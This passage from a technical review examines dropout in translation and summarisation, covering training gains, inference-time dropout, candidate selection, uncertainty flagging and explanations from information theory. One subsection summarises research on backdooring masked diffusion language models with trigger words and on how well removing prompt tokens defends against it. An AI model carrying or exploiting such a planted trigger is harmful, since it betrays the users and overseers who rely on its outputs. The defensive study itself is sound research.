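Instead, the summaries copied more. The share of four-word runs that did not appear in the article fell from 12.8% to 11.5%, compared with 82% in summaries written by people. ROUGE-1 rose slightly, from 38.14 to 38.35. The weight on generating words rather than copying them rose from 0.54 to 0.67 during training, but in use it was 0.17 with this dropout and 0.18 without it. Boutkan and colleagues suggest that the dropout trained the generator better without teaching the network to avoid copying.

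The effect depends on the model's setup. The main models had a coverage loss, which discourages the network from returning to the same words of the article. Without that loss, dropout lowered ROUGE-1 from 36.65 to 36.37 and raised the share of four-word sequences not found in the article from 16.3% to 16.8%. With four attention heads instead of one, the change in ROUGE was not significant, and new phrasing again increased slightly. A developer should therefore measure copying alongside ROUGE. For example, a little more copying could account for BART's 0.3-point gain from R-Drop.

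### Altered source texts

In *Towards Robust Neural Machine Translation*, Cheng, Tu and colleagues (2018) found that replacing one word in each test sentence with a synonym changed about 70% of a recurrent network's translations. They then trained the network to give the correct translation for both the original sentence and an altered copy. They also trained a second network to tell the two sentences' hidden representations apart, and trained the encoder to make them indistinguishable.

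They altered the copies by either replacing about a fifth of the words or adding a little Gaussian noise to every word's embedding. The table shows BLEU scores for Chinese-to-English translation on the texts they used to choose settings.

| Change to the test sentence | Ordinary training | Trained with replaced words | Trained with noisy embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 43.6 | 44.4 |
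| Five words swapped with a neighbour | 33.0 | 36.2 | 35.8 |
| Five words deleted | 28.7 | 31.8 | 30.9 |
| Five words replaced | 21.0 | 30.4 | 24.6 |

Training with replaced words raised BLEU by 2.2 on unaltered sentences and by 9.4 on sentences with five replaced words. On sentences with swapped or deleted words, the gain was only about 3 points, most of which was also present on unaltered text. Noisy embeddings improved translation generally but added almost no further robustness to any of these changes.

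The 9.4 is probably because training closely matched the test. Cheng and colleagues meant to replace words with similar ones, but their formula makes the most similar word at most $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely to be chosen as the least similar. With a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, most replacements must have been nearly random, like those in the test.

Replacing words with deliberately chosen substitutes works better than dropping words at random. In *Robust Neural Machine Translation with Doubly Adversarial Inputs*, Cheng, Jiang and Macherey (2019) altered a quarter of the source words during training. For each word, they used a language model to generate ten plausible substitutes, then used the gradient to pick the one most likely to raise the translation loss. They altered half of the decoder's input in a similar way so that the model would learn to recover from its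 own mistakes. The method increased training time by at most 20%.

On five Chinese-to-English test sets, their method raised BLEU by an average of 2.2 points, compared with 0.8 for setting 10% of source word vectors to zero. When they replaced 15% of the words in the test sentences with similar ones, the ordinary transformer's BLEU fell from 44.6 to 35.7 and theirs fell from 47.0 to 39.9, so their lead grew from 2.4 points to 4.2.

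Token Drop seems to protect even better. With 15% of source words blanked out, the ordinary transformer's score fell from 47.4 to 23.2 and Token Drop's from 48.8 to 41.6. But the test blanked out words with the same "unknown" symbol used throughout Token Drop's training. Zhang and colleagues also report beating the 2019 method, but the comparison is invalid because it sets their scores on blanked words against that method's published scores on a different test, which used similar words.

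Araabi and colleagues used more natural changes, such as turning "a child in India" into "my grandmother in China". Human judges rated the translations from 0 to 100. The tuned transformer's average score fell from 79.9 to 56.6 after the change without Joint Dropout, but only from 83.7 to 77.4 with it. These figures overstate the benefit because the test used the 100 sentences, out of 300, that the tuned transformer had translated best without Joint Dropout, so its scores were bound to fall when the sentences changed. The default transformer, whose scores were not used to choose the sentences, lost 12.8 points without Joint Dropout and 10.5 with it.

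None of these tests involved an attacker searching for the words that would most harm a particular model. The results support training on altered text when similar alterations are expected in use, but they are weak evidence that this training protects against attacks.

### Fine-tuning large language models

Large pretrained models may have made some of this special training unnecessary. *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* (2024) compared them with conventional models trained on a single language pair. The large models, including language models tuned to follow instructions, were much more robust to artificial errors in the source text, even when both translated clean text equally well. Models that handled artificial errors better also translated social media posts better.

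The older dropout rates don't transfer directly to these models either. A transformer trained only on 5,000 sentence pairs has to learn all its German from them, while a large language model has already learned German and needs the pairs only to adjust its translations. None of the dropout experiments above fine-tuned a large language model, so they can't show which rate is best for translation and summarisation systems in 2026.

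As with classifiers, fine-tuning on a small dataset can still cause overfitting, so it makes sense to compare dropout rates of 0 and 0.1 over several training runs and judge the outputs on held-out texts. Based on the translation results, unit dropout is worth trying first on the smallest datasets, without dropping source words.

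## Leaving dropout on when generating text

Training with dropout often improves translations and summaries, but leaving it on afterwards usually changes the output a lot. When Shen and colleagues ran a translation model once per text with 10% dropout, the output was very different from the output without dropout, and dropout did not undo the damage caused by adversarial inputs. Other researchers got slightly better summaries with dropout on, but only by generating 10 or 20 summaries of each text and keeping one.

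### One random output per text

Shen and colleagues used T5-base, a pretrained encoder-decoder model, to translate TED talks from English into French and German and to generate headlines for news articles from the Gigaword collection. A short instruction at the start of each input specified the task. They kept dropout on in the encoder and off in the decoder.

The attacker used TextBugger or TextFooler on a static copy of the model to find small changes to the source text that lowered the output's BLEU (on a scale of 0 to 1) as far as possible. The altered texts were then run through the static model and the randomised ones. This is a static transfer attack, and nobody tested an attacker who could query the randomised T5 directly.

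| Task and model | Unaltered texts | TextBugger | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, static | 1.00 | 0.470 | 0.481 |
| French, dropout | 0.62 | 0.398 | 0.395 |
| French, dynamic attention | 0.82 | 0.491 | 0.519 |
| German, static | 1.00 | 0.386 | 0.372 |
| German, dropout | 0.65 | 0.284 | 0.343 |
| German, dynamic attention | 0.88 | 0.422 | 0.419 |
| Headlines, static | 1.00 | 0.616 | 0.534 |
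| Headlines, dropout | 0.61 | 0.501 | 0.484 |
| Headlines, dynamic attention | 0.81 | 0.628 | 0.577 |

On attacked texts, leaving dropout on gave lower scores than the static model in all six comparisons, by 0.03 to 0.12. Dynamic attention, which weakens the attention that selected tokens receive, gave higher scores than the static model in all six, by 0.01 to 0.05. Combining dropout with dynamic attention lowered the score on unaltered texts slightly further and had no consistent effect on attacked texts.

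The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. The paper's discussion gives dropout an average of 0.3834 on attacked French texts, but the table gives 0.3963. The lower figure matches a second table in the appendix, which repeats the test with somewhat different results. For headlines under TextFooler, the static model scores 0.534 in one table and 0.631 in the other, a gap larger than any gain from dynamic attention. The static model has no randomness, so either the attacked texts differed or one figure is wrong. Still, with randomness in the encoder only, dropout scores below the static model and dynamic attention scores above it in every comparison in both tables.

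During generation, dynamic attention leaves the most attended tenth of the tokens unchanged and multiplies the attention on the next ones by 0.6, down to a rank drawn at random between 30% and 50% of the text's length. In a 20-token sentence, the top two tokens keep their full weight and the next four to eight lose some of theirs. Shen and colleagues chose these settings using attacked English-to-French texts, which may have inflated the French results, but the gains on German were about as large.

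The appendix shows that adding randomness to the decoder as well lowered every score on attacked texts. With dropout, the French score under TextFooler fell from 0.397 to 0.326 and the German score from 0.329 to 0.239. Dynamic attention lost its advantage and did worse than the static model in five of the six comparisons.

### A reference written by the model itself

The static model scores 1.00 on unaltered texts because the reference is its own output. Any other wording lowers the score, even if the translation is just as good. A score of 0.62 therefore shows that dropout changed much of the wording, but not whether the translations became worse.

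Suppose the static model writes "the straps look great and hold well". If a random version ends with "badly" instead of "well", it reverses the verdict and still gets a BLEU of 0.81. If it writes "good" instead of "great", it keeps the meaning and gets 0, because no run of four words matches. (Over a whole test set, BLEU pools the matches from all sentences, so one such sentence does not bring the total to zero.)

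Dropout presumably rewords the translations of attacked texts too, so the fall from 0.48 to 0.39 on French could be mostly harmless rewording on top of the damage from the attack. The experiment shows that dropout failed to restore the static model's original output, but it can't show whether dropout made the attacked translations worse for a reader.

Shen and colleagues observed that attacks on generation tend to change adverbs and the tense of verbs. If an attacker changes "hold" to "held", a faithful French translation should change tense too, which lowers its BLEU against the original output. A translation that keeps the original tense scores higher, and this could account for some of dynamic attention's small advantage.

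Scoring both models against human references would give a fairer comparison. The TED collection already contains human translations, so this would have taken little extra work. If the static model scored 0.35 and the dropout model 0.34, most of the rewording would be harmless, while a dropout score of 0.25 would point to a real loss of quality. BLEU would still penalize good translations that use unusual words, but it would do so for both models.

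Human judges could also mark missing or invented facts, ideally without knowing which model wrote which text. For attacked inputs, they should compare the translation with the altered source, since that is what the model had to translate. An easier check, which needs no judges, is to have the static model write a second translation by sampling its words at random, then score it against the first. If that score is also about 0.6, dropout's 0.62 probably reflects ordinary variation in wording.

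### Keeping the most typical of several summaries

Gidiotis and Tsoumakas (2022), in *Should We Trust This Summary?*, did score their outputs against summaries written by people. They took versions of BART and PEGASUS, another pretrained summarisation model, that others had already fine-tuned, and turned dropout on in every layer of the encoder and decoder. For each text they generated $N$ summaries $y_1, \dots, y_N$, with $N$ equal to 10 or 20, and kept the one most similar to the rest:

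$$\hat{y} = \underset{y_i}{\operatorname{argmax}} \sum_{j \neq i} \big[ \text{BLEU}(y_i, y_j) + \text{BLEU}(y_j, y_i) \big]$$

The sum counts each pair in both directions because BLEU can change when the two texts swap roles. The same comparisons give a disagreement score for the whole set:

$$\text{BLEUVarN} = \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i} \sum_{j \neq i} \big(1 - \text{BLEU}(y_i, y_j)\big)^2$$

It is 0 if all the summaries are identical and 1 if no pair has any overlap that BLEU can count.

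One of their examples is an article about the football club Torquay United, which had signed a defender, Myles Anderson, and a forward, Ruairi Keating. Three of PEGASUS's ten summaries differ only in the players' first names:

- A: Torquay United have signed defender Myles Anderson and striker Ruairi Keating.
- B: the same, but with Lewis Anderson and Ruairi Keating.
- C: the same, but with James Anderson and Myles Keating.

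A and B differ in one word out of eleven. They share 10 of 11 single words, 8 of 10 pairs, 6 of 9 runs of three and 4 of 8 runs of four, which gives a BLEU of 0.702. A and C score 0.496, and B and C score 0.483. All three have the same length, so both directions give the same result. The sums are then:

| Summary | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 × (0.702 + 0.496) | 2.40 |
| B | 2 × (0.702 + 0.483) | 2.37 |
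| C | 2 × (0.496 + 0.483) | 1.96 |

The method keeps A, which has both names right. The disagreement score is $(0.298^2 + 0.504^2 + 0.517^2)/3$, or 0.20.

But A beats B by only 0.03, and only because C wrongly calls the striker "Myles". That gives C one more word in common with A than with B, and BLEU counts the match regardless of whom the name refers to.

The full set of ten summaries has the same weakness. Nine mention Anderson, and his first name is Myles in three, Lewis in three, and Liam, Matt and James in one each. The method again kept A, but a vote on the first name would have been a tie between Myles and Lewis. A wrong name removes only a few of the word sequences that a summary shares with the others, so choosing the most typical text is a weak check on facts.

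The static summary also got both names right. It scored 52.6 on ROUGE-1, below A's 62.5, because it added that the deals ran until the end of the season, which is not in the human summary.

The gains in ROUGE-1 over whole test sets were small but consistent. XSum pairs BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. The emails come from the Enron collection, and their subject lines serve as the summaries.

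| Model and texts | Static | Selected from 10 | Selected from 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART, XSum | 42.69 | 42.97 | 43.07 |
| PEGASUS, XSum | 44.90 | 44.93 | 45.32 |
| BART, CNN and Daily Mail | 42.32 | 42.65 | 42.76 |
| PEGASUS, CNN and Daily Mail | 41.68 | 42.04 | 42.25 |
| PEGASUS, emails | 35.97 | 36.36 | 36.41 |

Gidiotis and Tsoumakas give no figures for repeated sets of draws, so it is hard to tell how much of a gain like 0.03 or 0.4 is due to chance. Using 20 draws takes considerable computation, since each summary needs 20 full searches for the best wording and 380 BLEU calculations, although the searches can run in parallel. Going beyond 20 draws brought diminishing returns. R-Drop, the training method that makes two random passes agree, improved BART by a similar 0.35 points on the CNN and Daily Mail articles and adds no computation when generating each summary.

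### What a single draw would have given

These gains do not contradict the T5 results. Shen and colleagues evaluated the output of a single run with dropout on, whereas Gidiotis and Tsoumakas ran their system 20 times and kept one result.

In the football example, a reader who received one of the ten summaries at random would have had a 60% chance of seeing the wrong first name for Anderson. Another example, an article about a hotel executive called Choe Peng Sum, went much worse. The ten summaries had almost nothing in common, with a disagreement score of 0.96, and one consisted of a closing bracket and a full stop. Selection protects a reader from that one. It can't produce a good summary if none of the draws is good, though, and the summary it kept called him John Choe. (The static model got his name wrong as well.)

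Gidiotis and Tsoumakas do not report the average ROUGE of a single draw, which would show how much dropout lowers quality before selection recovers some of it. They also did not attack their system, so their gains are not evidence of robustness. Choosing a typical output from many draws should make the result vary less, and with classifiers, less variable outputs often made the attacker's search easier.

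It is also unclear whether the improvement needs dropout. Choosing the candidate most similar to the others is a form of minimum Bayes risk decoding, an older method from machine translation that also works with a static model. A static model can produce different candidates by sampling words at random. The summarisation tests used a single static summary as the baseline, so the gain may come mostly from choosing among many candidates.

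A fairer comparison would give the static model the same number of candidates. *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* (Daheim, Meister and colleagues, 2025) did something close to this, allowing a single model and a set of four versions of a model the same number of comparisons between candidates. The four versions were created by drawing each weight from a normal distribution learned for that weight, rather than by dropout.

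The results were mixed. Using four random versions of a fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter Gemma model raised BLEU on English-to-German translation from 19.73 to 20.89. On XSum it raised ROUGE-1 from 33.04 to 33.39, but a single model with ordinary training and the same selection method reached 33.63. For an English-to-German model trained from scratch, with sampled candidates, the scores were 24.30 and 24.31. Random versions of a model can therefore help, but a test of dropout should include selection from one static model as a baseline, because it is a strong one.

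### Disagreement as a warning

Repeated draws may be more useful for finding bad summaries than for writing better ones. Gidiotis and Tsoumakas ranked the test texts by disagreement score and discarded the most uncertain ones. With PEGASUS and 20 draws, the average ROUGE-1 of the remaining summaries rose as follows:

| Share of texts discarded | XSum | CNN and Daily Mail | Emails |
|---|---|---|---|
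| 25% | +8.0% | +4.6% | +18.7% |
| 50% | +15.8% | +8.5% | +36.0% |
| 75% | +26.3% | +14.7% | +58.4% |

These are relative increases. The last one appears in the paper's discussion as a gain of 58 points, but 58.4% of 36.41 is about 21 points. The effect is smaller on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, possibly because more of the wording in their summaries comes from the articles.

The selected summaries were no longer consistently better than the static ones on the 10% to 20% of texts with the least disagreement. A developer could therefore publish the static summary, which has no dropout noise, and use the random draws only to decide which texts a person should check.

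This plan needs testing on the system in question, because a similar one failed elsewhere. *Early-Exit and Instant Confidence Translation Quality Estimation* (2025) examined a model that scores the quality of translations. Leaving dropout on made the scores worse, so the paper tried taking the score from a run with dropout off and the uncertainty from up to 100 runs with it on. That uncertainty predicted the score's errors very poorly. The same mismatch may not arise with summaries, which are text rather than numerical scores, but disagreement among runs with dropout on does not necessarily show how reliable the output is with dropout off.

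Sampling from a static model is again an alternative that takes less computation. Daheim and colleagues had a translation system withhold its output when its candidates disagreed. This worked well even with a single model, as long as the candidates were randomly sampled, and it worked better with several models. *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation* (2025) describes how to flag single words instead of whole texts by running the model repeatedly with dropout on and measuring how much the predicted probabilities vary.

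A high disagreement score can also mean that something is wrong with the input. Gidiotis and Tsoumakas (2021), in *Bayesian Active Summarization*, used the score to choose which articles people should summarise as training examples. With fewer than 150 of these examples, PEGASUS reached 95% of the ROUGE performance it has after training on all of XSum. But they warned that extreme scores often come from documents that are malformed, in another language or without real content, so they excluded documents that scored above a set limit.

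### Recent tests on larger models

Most of the evidence so far comes from models trained with dropout. Many large language models, including the Llama family, have no dropout layers, and adding dropout to them can do harm even at a very low rate. In *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025) dropped 1% of the outputs of the upper feed-forward networks while a model answered multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Accuracy fell from 70.1% to 67.5%, a loss of about 32 questions out of 1,221. When they instead added a little random noise to the same kind of outputs, accuracy was 70.8%.

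The models that Fornasiere and colleagues tested tolerated far higher dropout rates, but in those tests dropout affected only one sentence of the prompt. Here it stayed on while the model wrote out its reasoning, so it could disturb every step.

The pattern of dropout matters as well as the rate. *Breakdown of Autoregressive Multi-Step Reasoning Under Concentrated vs. Diffuse Attention Head Dropout* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 250 school mathematics problems while dropping some of its attention heads. Without dropout, the model solved 93.6%. At a nominal rate of 0.10, it solved 91.2% when the dropped heads were scattered independently and 78.8% when they were dropped in bursts. The 91.2% result is closer to what ordinary dropout would do, since ordinary dropout is also scattered, although dropping a whole head removes more at once than dropping a single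 unit.

Leaving dropout on affects some models much more than others. In *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference* (2026), 10 of 19 transformers were more accurate with dropout off than with it on at a rate of 0.1. The largest drop was in a version of RoBERTa fine-tuned for question answering, from 73.5% to 49.7%. The most affected models lost accuracy mainly on memory tasks, while their accuracy on reasoning tasks stayed fairly stable. These tests did not cover long-form writing, but the results are a good reason to measure the effect on each model before relying on a default rate.

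### Dropping words from the prompt

A developer without access to a model's hidden representations can still remove random words from its input. Cao, Huang and colleagues tried this as a defence against planted triggers in *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (May 2026). Masked diffusion language models start with an answer made entirely of mask symbols and fill it in over several steps. An attacker who controls the training can teach such a model to give a chosen output whenever a particular word, such as "scooted", appears in the question.

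The team tested LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a model of this type, and removed 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of the tokens in each question. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 5, with 4 or 5 counting as a pass. With complete questions, 85.3% of the clean model's answers passed and 82.0% of the compromised model's. When the team removed 10% or more of the tokens, the pass rates fell below 70% for the clean model and below 60% for the compromised one. When it removed less than 10%, the trigger still worked more than 90% of the time in most cases. Paraphrasing the question was hardly better. In a test with an emoji as the trigger, it lowered the pass rate from 82.8% to 66.4%, and the trigger still worked 94.9% of the time.

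Much of the failure occurs because random removal usually misses a short trigger. If the trigger is a single token, it remains 95% of the time when 5% of the tokens are removed, and 80% of the time when 20% are removed. Such a defence is unlikely to work unless it combines the answers to many shortened questions, as the voting methods for classifiers do. Word-substitution attacks often depend on several changed words together, so random removal might disrupt them more. But removing words damages ordinary answers whatever the type of attack, and this is a serious obstacle when questions are short, because the missing word may be the one the question is about.

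Removing other parts of the input can be harmless or even helpful. *DPad* (2025) also drops tokens in diffusion language models, but takes them from the empty positions after the passage the model is currently writing. Those positions contain only mask symbols, so the model keeps the whole question. Dropping tokens there sped up generation and improved accuracy on nearly all tasks for two LLaDA models.

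## Why dropout can harm generation more than classification

At a dropout rate of 0.1, text classifiers kept nearly all of their clean accuracy, but T5's translations of unaltered texts changed so much that their BLEU against the static model's output fell to about 0.6. Shen and colleagues attribute the difference to information lost when dropout removes part of the text from the hidden representation. In their view, this loss harms generation more because a translation or summary needs every word of the source, whereas a label depends on a few pivotal words.

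They say they believe this, but they did not measure how much information their models lost. Their generation experiments also differed from their classification experiments in more than the task. For generation, they used a different model, turned on dropout in only part of it, and scored its output against the static model's output. Any of these differences could explain part of the contrast.

### Information in a hidden representation

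Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Write $X$ for the text and $Z$ for its hidden representation. The information that $Z$ contains about $X$ is

$$I(X;Z) = H(X) - H(X|Z)$$

Here $H(X)$ is the uncertainty about the text, in bits, before anyone sees the representation, and $H(X|Z)$ is the uncertainty left afterwards. If there are 1,024 equally likely texts, $H(X)$ is 10 bits. A representation that identifies the text contains all 10 bits, while one that reveals only whether the text is favourable or unfavourable contains at most 1 bit.

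Dropout turns $Z$ into a noisier version $\tilde{Z}$ without looking at the text again. A basic theorem, the data processing inequality, states that such a step can't add information about the text or about the correct output $Y$:

$$I(X;\tilde{Z}) \le I(X;Z) \qquad \text{and} \qquad I(Y;\tilde{Z}) \le I(Y;Z)$$

A choice between two labels involves at most 1 bit of uncertainty, so a representation can lose most of its information about the text and still determine the label. A translation has to reflect nearly everything in the source, so a representation used for translation can lose much less information. This is a stronger form of Shen and colleagues' explanation because it doesn't require the label to depend on only a few words.

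However, the inequality only rules out an increase, and the loss may be tiny. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) argues that decoder-only language models map different prompts to different hidden states. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that the states then identify the input exactly, and the difficulty is computing the input from them.

Dropout removes little of the information a representation contains about its text. Suppose that in each of 768 units, no two of 1,024 texts produce the same value. Any one surviving unit is then enough to identify the text. At a dropout rate of 0.1, the chance of losing all 768 units is $0.1^{768}$, so the representation still contains practically all of the 10 bits needed to identify the text.

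Adilova, Geiger and Fischer (2023), in *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks*, proved a related result for inputs that vary continuously, such as idealised images. With ordinary dropout, the mutual information between input and representation is either infinite or zero, and it is zero only if the dropout pattern practically always blocks information from flowing through the network. They conclude that any finite estimate in this setting is "infinitely wrong". Text is discrete, so its information is finite, but estimates can still be misleading. A common method sorts each unit's values into bins and measures the entropy of the result. With small enough bins, a static network gets the maximum score, 10 bits for 1,024 texts, regardless of how well it works.

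If lost information explains the harm to translations, the later layers must be unable to use that information, even though an ideal observer could still recover it.

### Signals carried by many units

Usable information depends on how many units carry a signal. *On Compression Principle and Bayesian Optimization for Neural Networks* (2020) models a feature as a single bit that passes through a random gate. Suppose a unit outputs 1 for a favourable review and 0 for an unfavourable one, and both are equally common. After dropout, a 1 is certain to mean "favourable", but a 0 may come from an unfavourable review or from a dropped unit. At a rate of 0.1, the output is 1 with probability 0.45, and the remaining information is

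$$H(0.45) - \tfrac{1}{2} H(0.1) = 0.993 - 0.234 = 0.76 \text{ bits}$$

where $H(q)$ is the uncertainty of an event with probability $q$. If several units carry the same bit, the signal disappears only when dropout removes all of them at once:

| Units carrying the bit | Bits kept at a rate of 0.1 | Bits kept at a rate of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.72 |

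Redundancy protects weighted sums in the same way. In the earlier example of a sum of 4, a dropout rate of 0.1 produced noise equal to 33% of the sum when one unit contributed the whole sum, and 3% when a hundred units contributed to it.

This arithmetic undermines part of Shen and colleagues' explanation. Other things being equal, a label that depended on a few words would be more fragile than one supported by the whole text. Topic labels seem to have broad support, since RanMASK classified 91% of news items correctly with 90% of the words masked. RanMASK takes a vote over many masked copies of each text, and the correct label could win only if a large share of those copies were classified correctly. Sentiment labels seem to depend more on a few words, since RanMASK's accuracy on film-review sentences fell to chance at the same masking rate.

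Masking removes a whole word, while ordinary dropout removes a few entries from every word's vector. Attention can also copy information about one word into many other tokens' vectors. A sentiment label might therefore depend on the word "love" alone and still be supported by hundreds of vector entries.

Dropout probably changes some details in a generated text more easily than others. In Gidiotis and Tsoumakas's football example, all ten summaries named the right club, but a player's first name kept changing. Many units may have supported the club's name and only a few the first name, but Gidiotis and Tsoumakas did not examine the units.

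Dynamic attention sometimes made a classifier with dropout more stable. Shen and colleagues suggest this may be because weakening the most attended tokens keeps a few neurons from holding too much of the text, so dropping some neurons does less damage. Liu, Bauer and Manning suspect that training with dropout also creates redundancy by leading a network to store several copies of a fact. Neither team counted the units that carried a given piece of information.

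### Reconstructing text from a noisy vector

The closest thing to a direct test comes from privacy research. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) presents Vec2Text, a method for recovering a passage from the single vector that a model makes of it for use in search engines. Vec2Text guesses the passage, computes the vector of its guess, compares it with the target, and repeatedly corrects the guess. It recovered 92% of 32-token passages word for word.

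They then added Gaussian noise to the vectors. With a standard deviation of 0.01 per entry, search quality, averaged over 15 collections, fell by about 2%, while the BLEU of the reconstructed passages fell to 13% of its original value. The noise did far more damage to reconstruction, which needs every word, than to search, which needs only the gist, as Shen and colleagues' explanation would predict.

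The amount of noise is also comparable to that from dropout. For a vector of length 1 with 768 entries, noise of 0.01 per entry adds a random vector about 0.28 long, and dropout at a rate of 0.1 would add one about 0.33 long. The comparison is rough because it assumes a vector of length 1 and counts dropout only once, while a transformer applies it many times.

But the failure to reconstruct the text doesn't show that the information was lost. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) reports that a different method, ZSinvert, performed about as well with noise of 0.01 as without it, and that the vectors still worked for search. At 0.1, ZSinvert's score roughly halved, and the vectors were useless for search.

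The two results are not fully comparable, because ZSinvert's score counts shared words regardless of order, which is easier than matching runs of words. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) still describes conventional methods as largely ineffective on noisy vectors and proposes one that removes the noise first. Even so, Vec2Text may have failed largely because its decoder was trained only on clean vectors. T5's decoder could have a similar problem if it needs more precise encoder states than it gets under dropout, although training with dropout should reduce the problem somewhat.

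### Errors that build up

A generator could also do worse than a classifier simply because it makes more decisions. Suppose dropout changes any one decision with probability 2%. A classifier then keeps its label 98% of the time, but a generator that writes 25 words keeps its entire output only 60% of the time, since $0.98^{25} \approx 0.60$. This gap appears even if choosing each word is no harder than choosing the label and requires no more information.

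The real damage could be greater, because each new word depends on the words before it. If a translation begins with a different verb, the rest of the sentence may need a different construction.

Isolated changes at a rate of 2% would not explain T5's results, however. If each word changes independently with probability $q$ and the length stays the same, an $n$-word run survives with probability about $(1-q)^n$, and BLEU is about

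$$\big[(1-q)^{1+2+3+4}\big]^{1/4} = (1-q)^{2.5}$$

Setting $q = 0.02$ gives a BLEU of 0.95. For BLEU to fall to 0.62, about one word in six has to change. Either dropout changes word choices much more often than it changes labels, or early word changes lead to many later ones.

The calculation with 25 independent decisions also doesn't fit T5 exactly. Shen and colleagues applied dropout only in the encoder, which normally processes the source once and passes the same states to the decoder for every word. One random dropout mask can therefore damage the whole translation, while another leaves it nearly intact. Errors can still build up, but only through the words the decoder has already written.

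Research on pruning, the permanent removal of parts of a network, gives the best evidence for this explanation. In *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed either eight attention layers or eight feed-forward layers from Mistral-7B, an open language model. The table shows the model's scores in percent.

| Test | Full model | Without 8 attention layers | Without 8 feed-forward layers |
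|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, average of five | 69.3 | 69.8 | 64.3 |
| Generation, average of five | 22.3 | 13.2 | 0.8 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 48.4 | 36.2 | 0.0 |
| Short factual answers (NQ-Open) | 27.9 | 20.9 | 2.0 |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 13.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

The raw drops are not comparable, because guessing would score about 40% on the multiple-choice tests and close to zero on the generation tests. Removing the feed-forward layers reduced the model's above-guessing score by 17% on multiple choice and 96% on generation, so guessing does not explain the contrast. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) uses a similar correction to compare pruned models on multiple-choice and open questions.

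He and colleagues trace the failure to two causes. The first is the softmax, the function that turns a model's raw score for each word into a probability. If pruning changes the raw scores by $\Delta z$, the divergence between the old probabilities $P$ and the new ones $Q$ is approximately

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) \approx \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\Delta z)}{2T^2}$$

where the variance gives likely words more weight and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of words more or less random. Small changes in the raw scores can thus produce large changes in the probabilities. But the softmax never changes the order of the scores. A model that always picks the most probable word would pick the same word from the raw scores, so this cause matters mainly when the model samples its words at random.

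The other cause they give is that deviations carry over from one word to the next. When they compared the full and pruned versions of another model, Qwen-2.5-7B, on a single mathematics problem, the outputs were most similar at the first word and diverged sharply afterwards. The pruned model's answer broke down into random symbols after a few words.

Accumulated errors do not fully explain the harm, since they should affect long answers more than short ones. In the table, removing the attention layers lowered Mistral's score by 25% both on mathematics, which takes several steps of working, and on factual questions that need only a short answer. Its programming score fell by 97%, but programs are also unusually sensitive to a single wrong symbol. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) found that some pruned models lost much of their ability in mathematics and coding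 while their text remained largely fluent, so collapse into repetition does not fully explain the harm either.

*The Benchmark Illusion* suggests another reason why short answers suffer. A multiple-choice question includes the correct answer, so the model only has to recognise it. When a pruned model has to write the answer itself, the correct answer may no longer rank first, even if it can still be found, for example with a wider search. Similarly, the noisy vectors still contained information that one decoder could not use.

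Pruning is only a rough stand-in for dropout. It removes the same parts of a model at every step, often whole layers, and the pruned models had not been trained to work without them. Dropout at a rate of 0.1 removes scattered units, and T5 had been trained with it.

### Close choices and strict scores

A classifier's accuracy stays the same unless a predicted label changes, whereas almost every change of wording lowers a BLEU score. The choice of measure alone could therefore create much of the contrast between classification and generation.

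Suppose a classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.98, so its raw score is 3.9 higher than the other label's. A translation model choosing between "great" and "good" might give them probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, a raw score gap of only 0.2. If dropout adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to both gaps, it reverses the choice of word 34% of the time and practically never changes the label. However, the translation may be just as good with either word.

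This would explain how one word in six could change without much harm to a reader. Gidiotis and Tsoumakas's small gains in ROUGE are compatible with this explanation, although selecting among draws may have hidden the damage in a typical one. But names also changed, so some of the differences are factual errors rather than harmless rewording.

### Dropout on factual and commonsense questions

The effect of dropout also seems to vary between classification tasks. In *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, Caiado and Hahsler (2026) fine-tuned 19 transformers with up to about 355 million parameters on two kinds of true-or-false items. Factual items contained a question, a short extract from Wikipedia and a possible answer, while commonsense items contained an everyday situation and a possible continuation. Caiado and Hahsler tested five dropout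 settings with 100 random runs each. The table shows the average accuracy of the 19 models.

| Dropout rate in attention | Dropout rate in feed-forward layers | Factual items (%) | Commonsense items (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80.4 | 50.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 79.2 | 49.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 58.8 | 47.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 53.8 | 49.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 53.3 | 49.7 |

The heaviest dropout cut accuracy by 27 points on factual items and by 1 point on commonsense items. (The paper's conclusion gives 8.7 and 2.3 points, which match neither its table nor its abstract.) Caiado and Hahsler suggest that recalling a fact requires precise activations, while reasoning uses redundant representations that still work when many units are dropped.

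The commonsense figures can't support this. Half of the items were true, so guessing would score 50%, and the models averaged 50.8% even without dropout. Most of them had evidently not learned the task, so dropout had no learned ability to impair. A useful comparison would cover only models that do well on both tasks. DeBERTa-v3-small comes closest, with 92.2% on factual items and 66.9% on commonsense items at a dropout rate of 0.1.

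The test set was also small, with 100 items of each kind, because 800 of the 1,000 test samples mentioned in the abstract were used for training. For a single model scoring near 50%, that gives a standard error of 5 percentage points. Repeating each test 100 times averages out the noise from dropout but not the random variation in which items were in the test set.

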